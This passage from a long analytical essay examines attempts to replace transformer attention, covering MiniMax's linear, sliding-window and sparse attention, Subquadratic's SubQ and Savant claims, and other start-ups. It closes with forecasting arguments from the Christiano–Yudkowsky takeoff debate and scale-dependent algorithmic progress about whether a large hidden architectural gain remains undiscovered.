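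The remaining reasons concerned how efficiently the model runs. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens. But Sun wrote that it was far more sensitive to rounding, which made its state hard to store in fewer bits. Services also needed good ways to reuse saved work when a new request repeats earlier text, and to combine linear layers with speculative decoding. Sun thought all three problems looked solvable, and *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* also treats them as limits of current software, not of every efficient design.

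Sun also said that testing is difficult, because a reliable comparison takes more compute on harder tasks and an experiment can give opposite results on last month's data and today's. Given those doubts, full attention was the safe choice, but it left M2 with a context less than a fifth as long as M1's.

### The failed conversion to sliding windows

MiniMax also tried to make M2 more efficient by replacing some of its full attention with sliding-window attention. It started from a model trained with full attention and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried different proportions of sliding-window attention, mixed the two kinds between and within layers, and adjusted the position encoding. The table adds to the RULER results given earlier. The last three rows come from versions with further training on example answers.

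| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Retrieving several facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating a rare language into English from a grammar book | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translating English into that language | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer-service agent, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |
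| Customer-service agent, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

Scores on MMLU and MATH did not drop, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the large drop on the translation tests. Translation scores probably fell because the model has to keep returning to different parts of a long grammar book.

Sun's explanation is that attention heads specialised in retrieval and copying form early in pre-training, and later training can hardly change them. A head that has learned to search the whole text can't work properly if it is limited to a short window. MiniMax tried to identify these heads and leave them with full attention, but couldn't find them all.

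These are the best measurements MiniMax has published on the question, but they don't cover linear attention or models trained with windows from the start.

### The replies

Torsten Scholak, whose team develops hybrids, replied within a week in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025). He argued that MiniMax had found efficient attention unready for its products, not fundamentally broken. His team had run into the same software problems. He also wrote that the failed conversion was to Lightning Attention, but MiniMax had converted the model to sliding-window attention. His mistake makes the case against linear attention look stronger than it is.

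Scholak thought MiniMax had overlooked a way to decide where full attention is needed. In Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, each layer can switch between full, windowed and linear attention during training, and a search then picks the best arrangement. A 36-layer model with 3 full, 7 windowed and 26 linear layers has about 30.5 billion possible arrangements. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model beat Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and generated text 21 times as fast at 64,000 tokens. Beating a model less than half its size is weak evidence of quality, and Scholak acknowledged that nobody had published results for this method near M2's size.

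His point about demand is stronger. M2 works best when it keeps its reasoning from earlier turns, so its context grows throughout a conversation and full attention takes steadily more compute.

Moonshot released Kimi Linear the day after Scholak's post and reported that its hybrid beat full attention. Scholak noted that M2 was about five times larger than Kimi Linear, so MiniMax's warning about scale could still have been right. Kimi K3 has since weakened that objection by doing well on long tasks with about 12 times as many parameters as M2.

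### Was Lightning Attention the problem?

Moonshot might have succeeded because it used a better kind of linear attention. Lightning Attention only adds new values to a state that decays at a fixed rate, while Kimi Delta Attention corrects stored values and sets its decay rates based on the text.

In the earlier example, Anna is in room 12, Ben is in room 7, and Anna then moves to room 30. With a fixed decay of 0.9 per token, Lightning Attention would end with 39.7 for Anna (0.81 × 12 + 30) and 6.3 for Ben. A delta-rule layer can return exactly 30 and 7. In multi-hop reasoning, a wrong answer to one lookup can make the next one retrieve the wrong item, so Lightning's errors could plausibly cause the deficit MiniMax saw.

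Small experiments give this explanation mixed support. In Ai2's 1-billion-parameter hybrids, Gated DeltaNet did better than Mamba-2, which, like Lightning Attention, has no delta rule. But Qiao and colleagues, using much smaller models, found almost no difference in loss between hybrids with Lightning Attention and hybrids with Gated DeltaNet. MiniMax also used full attention in fewer layers than Moonshot, one in eight compared with about one in four, although that ratio mattered little in Ai2's tests.

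The update rule probably explains part of the reasoning deficit. It can't explain MiniMax's complaints about software, because the state of a delta-rule layer is also sensitive to rounding and awkward to reuse. The two companies may have disagreed partly because MiniMax, unlike Moonshot, was unwilling to work on these problems in 2025. We can't separate these causes from MiniMax's experience alone, because the company built only one large hybrid, with one kind of linear layer and one ratio.

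### M3's sparse attention

M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which selects earlier text in two stages.

A small index first scores every earlier token against the current one. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. With three-token blocks, for example, a block with scores of 1, 1 and 9 would beat one with scores of 4, 4 and 4, even though its average is lower. A single important name can therefore get its block selected. The layer then applies ordinary softmax attention to the 16 selected blocks, which contain at most 2,048 tokens and always include the current token's block.

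DeepSeek's version selects individual tokens and uses the same selection for all heads. MiniMax's version selects whole blocks, which GPUs can read more efficiently, and makes a separate selection for each group of heads.

Lai and colleagues tested the method on models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The sparse model's loss was almost indistinguishable from the full-attention model's throughout training. On a text of a million tokens, the sparse model needed 28.4 times fewer attention operations per token, processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. Like DeepSeek's indexer, the index still scans the whole text. If each index key holds 128 numbers, a size that reproduces the 28.4-fold figure, the index accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining operations, and the saving can't exceed 32-fold however long the text.

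The figures for M3 itself are different because they compare it with M2. NVIDIA's *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3* reports that M3 uses one twentieth of M2's computation per token at a million tokens, and *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that M3 processes prompts 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast. M2 doesn't support texts that long, so no M2 user would have seen those gains.

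Unlike the sliding windows, sparse attention also worked in a converted model. Lai and colleagues took a model trained with full attention on 2.6 trillion tokens and trained it with sparse attention for another 400 billion. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another set of long-text tasks, it scored 45.9, compared with 46.5 for full attention. If Sun was right about the retrieval heads, it makes sense that sparse attention worked better than sliding windows, because a head in a sparse layer can still reach any earlier token that the index finds.

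Sparse attention also avoids some of the software problems that Sun described. M3 keeps an ordinary KV cache, so a service can reuse earlier computation without saving copies of a state. vLLM's first M3 release supported this and speculative decoding, though its developers still had to write new code for the sparse layers. The disadvantage is that M3 needs more memory, because it has to store keys and values in all 60 of its layers. MiniMax-Text-01 could fit a million tokens on one machine because 70 of its 80 layers needed no cache.

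## Has an outside company come close to a surprise lead?

No outside company has publicly shown a lead over the best transformers. Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, has come closest to appearing to have one. Outside tests support some of its speed claims, but it keeps the details of its method secret. The method is sparse attention, not recurrence, and the company made its June 2026 model by converting someone else's transformer. By the company's own figures, its December model trails Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 on three of the four tests with scores for both.

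### Subquadratic's launch

Subquadratic went public in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026), then the chief executive, claimed that the computation the company's model needs grows only linearly with the length of the text. He reported a research result at 12 million tokens, where the design supposedly cut attention's computation almost 1,000-fold. He also reported a 52-fold speed-up over FlashAttention, which was at a million tokens according to SoylentNews. His post also gives the saving in computation as 63%, or 2.7-fold, which hardly fits a 52-fold speed-up. He probably meant 63-fold, since the company's figure in June was 64.5.

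SubQ's launch included two scores on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can retrieve several pieces of information spread through a long text. A research model scored 83, while the production model scored 65.9 in a third party's test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74, so only the research model, which customers couldn't use, beat it. The production model still did far better than Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 32.2.

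One engineer said SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", according to The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*. Exame's *Startup diz ter superado limite do ChatGPT e provoca pedidos de revisão* (2026) reports that critics also complained that the company had chosen tests that suited its design, mainly long-text retrieval and programming. They wanted results in mathematics, general reasoning and languages other than English.

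### A converted transformer

A former OpenAI researcher guessed that SubQ was an existing open model fine-tuned to use sparse attention, and Verdict reports that Subquadratic later conceded it hadn't trained the model from scratch. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, published in June by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, describes how they converted an open-weight transformer with a context of 262,000 tokens into the company's next model. They replaced its attention with their own version, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), and extended the context in stages to 2 million tokens. This took roughly one trillion tokens of further pre-training, according to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). DeepSeek had used about the same amount to convert its own model to sparse attention the year before.

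Ramirez and colleagues don't name the original model or give its scores, so readers can't tell how much ability the conversion preserved. They also decline to explain how SSA chooses which tokens to attend to, but their efficiency figures suggest that each token attends to about 8,000 others. In a text of a million tokens, each token has about 524,000 others before it on average, and SSA cuts attention's operations by a factor of 64.5. At 12 million tokens, SSA attends to 0.13% of token pairs, which gives the same number. DeepSeek's V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens.

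SSA can use any earlier token, so it presumably has to store something for all of them, as a transformer does but a recurrent model doesn't. SubQ would therefore count as a modified transformer under most definitions. If it took the lead, Rush would have a hard time counting it for his side of the wager.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Subquadratic hired Appen, a data company that also evaluates models, to check its results. In May, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) reported in *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* that SSA ran 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at a million tokens. The technical report gives the same ratio for a single attention layer timed on an H100, where SSA took about 1 second and FlashAttention-2 took about 54.

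The gain for a whole model would be much smaller. In the large transformer from the earlier example, attention takes 88% of the operations to process a million tokens. If running time is proportional to the number of operations, making attention 56 times as fast would make the whole model about seven times as fast. FlashAttention-2 is also an old baseline. Its successor runs up to twice as fast on the same chip.

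Appen's second evaluation covered retrieval and programming. In *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) hid one fact in each of 50 texts at each of four lengths. The model found all 50 facts at 1 million and 2 million tokens, and 49 of 50 at 6 million and 12 million. With so few texts, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%. The two longest tests used a "nano" variant, although Subquadratic credits those results to SubQ 1.1 Small. The results are still good evidence that the company's models can retrieve a single fact from texts far longer than most models accept.

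### Is the selection step really linear?

Subquadratic says that the work SSA does to find the right tokens grows linearly, whereas the work of DeepSeek's indexer grows quadratically. This is the most important claim, and the only support for it is still the company's word. If it's true, Subquadratic has solved a problem that DeepSeek and MiniMax have only reduced.

Ramirez and colleagues calculate that a layer of DeepSeek's V3.2 needs about 9,700 trillion operations to process a million tokens, while an SSA layer needs 568 trillion. But they give the same 568 trillion for DeepSeek's main attention without the indexer, and the two figures match at all eight lengths they list. Their calculation therefore includes practically no operations for SSA's own selection step. Either that step needs almost none, or they left it out of the comparison meant to show SSA's advantage.

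The timings are better evidence, provided they include selection. SoylentNews reproduces a report that SSA was 7.2 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times as fast at a million. A perfectly linear method's advantage should grow about eightfold over that eightfold increase in length. SSA's grew 7.25-fold, which is close to linear. But the same figures would fit a method with a small quadratic part that takes about a tenth of the time at a million tokens and well over half at 12 million. Outsiders would need timings at greater lengths, or a description of the method, to tell which is the case.

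Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told The Next Web that Subquadratic may have built something "real and useful", but that the public evidence didn't show it had solved the quadratic bottleneck. His assessment still seemed right after the June evaluation.

### What the tests don't measure

Finding one fact in unrelated text is an easy form of recall, and even Nvidia's pure Mamba-2 model almost always managed it. SubQ 1.1 Small averaged 99.1% on RULER, which includes harder tasks, at 128,000 tokens. That is about half the length the model supported before its conversion from a transformer. The score suggests that the conversion did little damage at that length, but it doesn't show how well the model handles hard retrieval at 12 million tokens.

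The science and programming tests are even less informative about SSA, because most of their questions are short. A layer that can attend to 8,000 tokens can cover an entire short question, as full attention would, so SSA's selection matters only if the model writes a long chain of reasoning. SubQ 1.1 Small scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5.5. It scored 89.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, with a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Much of this ability probably came from the original model.

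The June results omit MRCR v2. Ramirez and colleagues explain that versions of the model with higher MRCR scores often did worse on realistic work with code and contracts, as judged by their own team. Optimising for one benchmark can easily have that effect. But the production model had also scored lower than GPT-5.5 on MRCR, and nobody outside the company can check the team's judgments that replaced it.

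They also acknowledge that they ran no controlled experiments comparing different architectures given the same long-text training. They found that this training was the most consistent source of better retrieval, so full attention or a hybrid might have gained as much from it.

### Savant

Subquadratic announced its first generally available language model on 2 December in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). The model has a context of 4 million tokens, a third of the length advertised in May. Alex Whedon, who had by then replaced Dangel as chief executive, said that customers need time to adjust to such long inputs (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*).

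The table shows Subquadratic's own test results, with prices from its *SubQ Savant* page. AA-LCR tests reasoning over several documents, DeepSWE tests software engineering, and Fin-RATE tests financial analysis.

| | Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| DeepSWE | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| Fin-RATE | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 46.4 |
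| GPQA Diamond | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.50 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $0.75 |

Subquadratic advertises Savant at one twentieth of Sonnet's price. OpenAI's Luna is closer to Savant in quality, and Savant costs between half and two thirds as much as Luna. A start-up may price below cost to attract customers, so even that saving may not come from the architecture. The table omits the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Subquadratic describes Savant as only approaching the Sonnet class.

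Savant's speed on long texts is more impressive. Subquadratic reports that the model starts to answer after 10.3 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with 4 million. The wait grows 4.4 times for four times the text, while the large example transformer with full attention would need about 15 times as many operations. These timings cover the whole model, not one layer, and customers can now check them. They support the claim of nearly linear growth if the service uses the same amount of hardware at both lengths. Savant also scored 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, a much harder test than finding single hidden facts, as in June, but that result still needs independent confirmation.

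The commercial advantage depends on how many people want such long inputs. Whedon told Dotson that the businesses his company works with usually limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, attention takes about half of the example transformer's operations, so eliminating them would only halve the total. Whedon thinks customers would do better with more text, and cheap long inputs may well persuade some of them to try it.

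### Magic, Liquid AI, Manifest AI and Pathway

In August 2024, Magic, which develops AI for programming, announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a context of 100 million tokens. Magic said its method needed about 1,000 times less computation per generated token than attention in Llama 3.1 405B at that length. The main evidence was HashHop, a test Magic designed in which the model follows chains of random strings. This is harder than finding one fact, because random strings give no hints about which items matter. But HashHop doesn't test whether the model can write good software, and Magic described its prototype as far smaller than the leading models. The company doesn't seem to have released LTM-2-mini or published an outside evaluation of it.

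Liquid AI, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released three models in September 2024, the largest with 40 billion parameters, and claimed that the smallest clearly outperformed transformers of its size. In July 2025 it released its LFM2 models, which have at most 1.2 billion parameters and are intended for phones and laptops. They still use ordinary attention in six layers, alongside ten layers of short convolutions, which mix only neighbouring tokens. Liquid AI therefore found a use for a different architecture on small devices, but not a way to surpass the largest transformers.

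Manifest AI's Brumby-14B-Base, from October 2025, replaces all standard attention with power retention, a form of linear attention with an unusually large state. The company reported that training took 60 hours on 32 graphics processors and cost about $4,000. Training was so cheap because Manifest AI started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which had already been trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Brumby did well in mathematics, but its scores fell on tests of general knowledge such as MMLU. As with other converted models, its results don't show that a recurrent model could have learned as much from scratch.

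Pathway's design, the Dragon Hatchling, is inspired by networks of neurons in the brain. Pathway reported in a September 2025 paper that the design matched transformers built like GPT-2 at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is a weak baseline, as Pythia was for Mamba.

In May 2026 Pathway staged a debate with Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, two of the transformer's inventors. Both had a stake in the question. Kaiser had invested in Pathway. Jones had co-founded Sakana AI, a laboratory that also looks for alternatives, and had said publicly that he was sick of transformers. Their wish for something better is notable because they know the design so well. But they can't settle by argument whether the Dragon Hatchling would still perform well at 100 billion parameters, and Pathway has published no comparison near that size.

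### Do these companies just lack compute?

None of the five companies has published a matched comparison with a modern transformer at large scale. Subquadratic and Manifest AI reused a transformer's weights, so their scores partly measure another company's training. Magic and Subquadratic emphasised very long texts, where their designs save the most and few rivals have scores to compare. Pathway and Liquid AI made their strongest claims about small models.

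The companies reply that they can't afford frontier-scale training runs, which is a fair explanation for why none of them has built a rival to GPT-6 Astra. A start-up with $29 million also can't repeat years of work on data and post-training. Converting an existing model is a sensible way to test an idea on a small budget.

An outside company can afford a controlled experiment. Moonshot compared Kimi Linear with full attention using models with 3 billion active parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^22 operations per model. At 30% of an H100's peak speed and an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each model would cost about $50,000, plus the cost of the extra work for long texts. Subquadratic says it ran more than a hundred long-text experiments, so it should have been able to afford one more pair of models. Magic had raised about $465 million by the time it announced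 LTM-2-mini. Trade secrecy doesn't prevent such a test either, since a company could let an outside evaluator compare the two models without publishing the method.

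## What does this record say about undiscovered architectural gains?

The search for a successor to the transformer is good evidence that replacing attention with a fixed-size memory won't make training ten times as efficient. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of design, because few researchers have looked for them and small experiments could have missed them.

Capable teams have looked for a successor to the transformer since 2020, and their best matched experiments show a gain of about 1.5- to 2-fold. If a tenfold gain were available, somebody would probably have found it by now. This argument is convincing only if the teams searched widely, their tests could reveal such a gain, and they would have published it.

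### Why a crowded search should leave little to find

Good research ideas may be scarce for the same reason that obvious bargains are rare on the stock market, where traders buy them until the price rises. If a training run costs $500 million, a method that needs a tenth of the compute saves $450 million, so developers have a strong reason to look for one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that AI would probably transform the world gradually, because someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the real thing. He thought history offered few cases of a "secret sauce", a single missing insight that makes a technology suddenly powerful. But he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast transition, according to Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano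 On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano defended his view against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could arrive abruptly and be catastrophic. In their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano said that individual projects often improve suddenly, but that the leading ones "have picked the low hanging fruit". He later discussed with Cotra and Yudkowsky whether advanced AI would be more like an innovation or an industry. Christiano argued that innovations start small and need much improvement before they matter. By then, he said, many people are working on them and large jumps are rare.

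Go illustrates Christiano's point. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate, made in about five. After allowing for better hardware and other complications, Christiano put it about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

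Progress since 2018 mostly fits this account. Kimi Delta Attention developed from the linear attention of 2020 through a series of modest improvements, and competitors were using it about a year after Moonshot published it. The transformer also fits fairly well. Language modelling in 2017 was closer to Go than to today's industry, since a team could train a competitive translation model on one machine.

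Companies spend enormous sums on improving transformers and very little on replacing them. Alternative architectures may therefore be a neglected field, and Christiano's own reasoning allows for jumps in such fields. Go seems to have been one, since DeepMind's competitors included programs written mostly by one person. A jump in alternative architectures would still have to be very large to matter, because a new design must beat heavily refined transformers, not just earlier alternatives.

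### The case for jumps

Yudkowsky objects that a technology's predecessor can contain nearly all the same ideas and have almost none of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not built spaceships. His possible examples in AI are the transformer and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He thinks AlphaFold 2 did so well because only DeepMind knew how to combine many existing ideas.

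Combining known parts could in principle also produce a large architectural gain, but the combined gain from the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested was smaller than their separate gains implied.

Yudkowsky also describes systems that work only once someone supplies a missing trick. DeltaNet is a mild example, since it was little used until researchers found a way to train it in parallel. Its descendants now make up most of the sequence layers in Kimi K3. This shows that a good design can be published and go unused, although the gain in this case was modest.

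He also doubts the comparison with markets. Even heavily traded markets reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, and AI has fewer competitors and higher barriers to entry. The market for architectures is probably even less efficient, because a researcher may need a very expensive experiment to prove that a promising architecture works, whereas a trader can buy an underpriced share in seconds. If competitors can then copy the result, the company that paid for the experiment gains little from it. Companies therefore have reason to search less than the possible benefit to the field would justify.

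In another exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed EfficientZero, a system that reportedly needed far less practice than its predecessors to learn Atari games. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view. The result is weak evidence about language models, because less practice doesn't necessarily mean less compute, and game-playing systems attracted far less investment.

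The transformer is the best example of a jump, with a larger gain than any hybrid has brought since. It is only a partial example, though, because much of the improvement had already come from adding attention to recurrent networks.

In *AI Architecture*, the economist Robin Hanson recommends using the past frequency and size of innovations to predict future ones. Language modelling has had one architectural change of this size in the 29 years since the LSTM. At that rate, the chance of another in the next five years is about 16%. If the addition of attention to recurrent networks in 2014 also counts, the chance is about 29%. One or two events are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they make a forecast of zero chance over five years look overconfident.

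### What have researchers searched for?

Most alternatives to the transformer were attempts to process long texts with less compute, not to learn more from the same compute. In large models trained on passages of a few thousand tokens, attention uses so little of the compute that eliminating that share entirely could not have made training ten times as efficient. So the lack of a tenfold gain is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about what a search for better learning would find.

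The searches also weren't independent. Nearly all the designs are versions of one equation, so they are less informative about undiscovered gains than the same number of unrelated designs would be.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes thinks the small gains since 2018 support the view that researchers quickly approach the limits of what an approach can do with the available data and hardware. He doesn't extend this to a switch to a fundamentally different approach, which he expects eventually. Diminishing returns from improving the transformer are weak evidence about what might replace it.

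Researchers may also have stopped searching because buying more compute worked so well. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI scaling, was once very interested in automated searches for better architectures. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, he concludes that this work was "just a waste of compute" compared with enlarging a standard model. If so, developers were right to search less, but their failure to find something better is weaker evidence that nothing better exists.

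Hardware narrows the search further. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks themselves lacked suitable hardware for decades, until researchers began using processors designed for video games.

The transformer's rivals also had to run well on graphics processors, which is probably part of why they are so alike. Byrnes notes that newer processors are presumably better tailored to transformers than those of 2019, so it may be getting harder for an unusual design to compete.

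The hardware lottery is a good reason to think better designs exist, but a weaker reason to expect a surprise. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the transformer's operations but uses only 4% of a processor's capacity, while the transformer uses 40%. Training would then take just as long. A developer would need new chips to benefit, and designing and manufacturing them takes years. Google, which already designs its own processors, would be in a better position than most.

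Researchers seldom publish failures, so they have probably tried more ideas than the literature shows. This strengthens the case that little remains to be found, though the case is weaker because leading companies also keep some of their successes secret.

### Gains that small experiments miss

Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods could make small models worse and large models better. Suppose a successor ties with the transformer at 10^20 operations, and its gain over the transformer grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did in their experiments.

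| Successor's training compute | Gain over the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | 0.03 |
| 10^18 | 0.17 |
| 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 6 |
| 10^24 | 36 |
| 10^26 | about 210 |

A university group testing the successor at 10^18 operations would find that it needed six times as much compute as a transformer, and would probably abandon it. The transformer never had this problem because, on the fitted curves, it ties with the LSTM at about 10^13 operations. A modern processor can do that many in less than a second, so any realistic experiment would have used more compute and shown the transformer ahead.

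Testing at several sizes would reveal the successor's promise, because its disadvantage would shrink from 36-fold at 10^16 operations to sixfold at 10^18. But someone would have to run the second test despite a terrible result in the first. Researchers have tested xLSTM and hybrids at several sizes and found no convincing sign of a better scaling exponent than the transformer's, so a large hidden gain is unlikely for those designs. These tests provide no evidence about designs that failed one small test and were never scaled up.

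The best real example of a hidden gain is the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced Kaplan and colleagues' original error to their small experiments, the way they counted parameters, and a training setting they kept constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the Kaplan and Chinchilla approaches perform about equally at 10^20 operations, but that the correction yields a tenfold or greater gain for the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of less than tenfold across much of the range developers use.

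The correction needed no new architecture or hardware, yet well-funded teams missed it for two years. Byrnes suggests that it mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. Researchers found it fairly soon after it became valuable. The example supports the possibility of hidden gains, but it also suggests that developers find them soon after reaching the scale at which they matter.

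Mixture-of-experts may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both found that the gain grows with compute, yet the larger gain comes from the smaller budget, so the results differ too much to establish its size. If either study is roughly right, developers have already found one gain much larger than twofold since the transformer, although the idea behind it was public even before the transformer.

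Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is at scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that removing low-quality training data helps at small budgets but hurts when compute is plentiful. Similarly, MiniMax's hybrid looked as good as full attention until larger tests showed that it was weak at multi-step reasoning. A poor result in a small model is still a bad sign for most designs.

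### What scale-dependence means for AI-driven research

If AI systems took over most AI research, they might improve their own software very quickly, even without more computing hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Its likelihood depends partly on whether these systems could find large gains through experiments that need little computing power.

Forethought contrasts two views of how researchers discover improvements. In the first, an improvement's value doesn't depend on scale, so researchers can find it in experiments of any size. In the second, its value does depend on scale, so each increase in compute makes a new set of improvements worth finding. Larger experiments would also make good ideas easier to recognise in this second case, because a large advantage is visible even when the implementation is poor.

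The second view suggests slower progress when compute is fixed. Forethought puts the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold, but at only 155-fold if developers had been limited to 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and most of the remaining gain would still come from the transformer. These figures are higher than those in Gundlach and colleagues' current paper, presumably because Forethought used an earlier version. Epoch AI also considers scale-dependent innovations a compute bottleneck for AI systems that try to improve themselves.

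Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If the explosion happened after training runs had reached 10^32 operations, AI researchers might find many improvements that are useless at 10^27, and past progress would be a poor guide. Forethought considers the matter uncertain, but the argument for slower progress has better support because it rests on measurements, although heavily extrapolated ones. Nobody knows what improvements larger budgets would make available.

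The same reasoning applies to proposals to slow AI development. Forethought argues that limiting the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, because it would also slow algorithmic progress. Preventing algorithmic discoveries while compute grows would be much harder. In Forethought's example, even a badly implemented transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM today, so researchers would eventually notice it.

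### An illustrative calculation

A simple Bayesian calculation shows how much the failed search should change someone's mind. The numbers are invented for illustration, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an architecture with a tenfold gain at leading budgets is within researchers' reach. Assume also that if it exists, there is an 80% chance that someone has tried it, and that if someone tried it and recognised the gain, there is a 75% chance that they published it. Small tests would reveal the gain 90% of the time if we assume they are informative, and 10% of the time if we assume they are uninformative.

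Suppose the architecture exists in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, and someone tries it in 240. With informative tests, researchers recognise the gain in 216 worlds, publish it in 162 and keep it secret in 54. Nobody has published such a gain in our world, so we can rule out those 162. Of the remaining 838 worlds, 700 have no such architecture, 84 have one that nobody has recognised, and 54 have one that is being kept secret. The second column repeats the calculation with uninformative tests.

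| Conclusion | Small tests are informative | Small tests are uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| No tenfold gain exists | 84% | 71% |
| One exists, but nobody has recognised it | 10% | 28% |
| One exists, and someone is keeping it secret | 6% | 1% |

The chance that a tenfold gain exists falls from 30% to 16% if small tests are informative, but only to 29% if they aren't. The 16% and 29% figures assume an 80% chance that someone has tried the right design. If researchers have searched less widely and that chance is 30%, even informative tests lower the estimate only to about 25%.

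Secrecy becomes more likely if only large companies can run the tests that matter. If these companies' tests reveal the gain half the time and they publish only a fifth of such discoveries, the chance of a secret gain is about 10%, with the other numbers unchanged.

### Is the gain absent, hidden or secret?

The best conclusion is that no design that replaces attention with a fixed-size memory offers a tenfold gain in training efficiency. Researchers have tested several of these designs at more than one scale and can explain their main weakness, poor recall. The conclusion doesn't extend to designs that run inefficiently on current chips or that nobody has tried to scale.

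A hidden gain could have more abrupt effects now than the transformer did in 2017. The transformer's advantage grew along with training budgets, which gave competitors time to adopt it. Today's budgets are already large, so a company that discovered the successor in the table could have a 36-fold gain as soon as it could afford a run of 10^24 operations. The main obstacle is probably that the company would first need a reason to keep testing a design that loses at small scale.

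There is some evidence that companies keep smaller gains secret. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in early 2025 that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. These figures include gains from better use of hardware as well as architecture, and Byrnes suspects that some of them are double-counted. For example, a company might buy more chips, see the share of their capacity it uses fall from 60% to 40%, and then restore it to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain on top of the added chips would overstate progress. In the same passage, Amodei wrote that all models at the time used the basic transformer architecture, which suggests that he knew of no secret replacement.

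A company with a secret tenfold gain should also have noticeably better models, since the gain would equal about 20 months of growth in training budgets at the recent rate. Yet Kimi K3, whose architecture is public, came within three points of the best closed models on an independent index in July 2026. If a gap this small is a quarter as likely when a competitor has a secret tenfold gain as when none does, the 6% in the table falls to about 2%.

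This evidence can't rule out a recent discovery, because a company needs time to turn a new architecture into a finished model. A company could also use the gain to make its models cheaper instead of better, and outsiders rarely know how much compute a leading model took to train.
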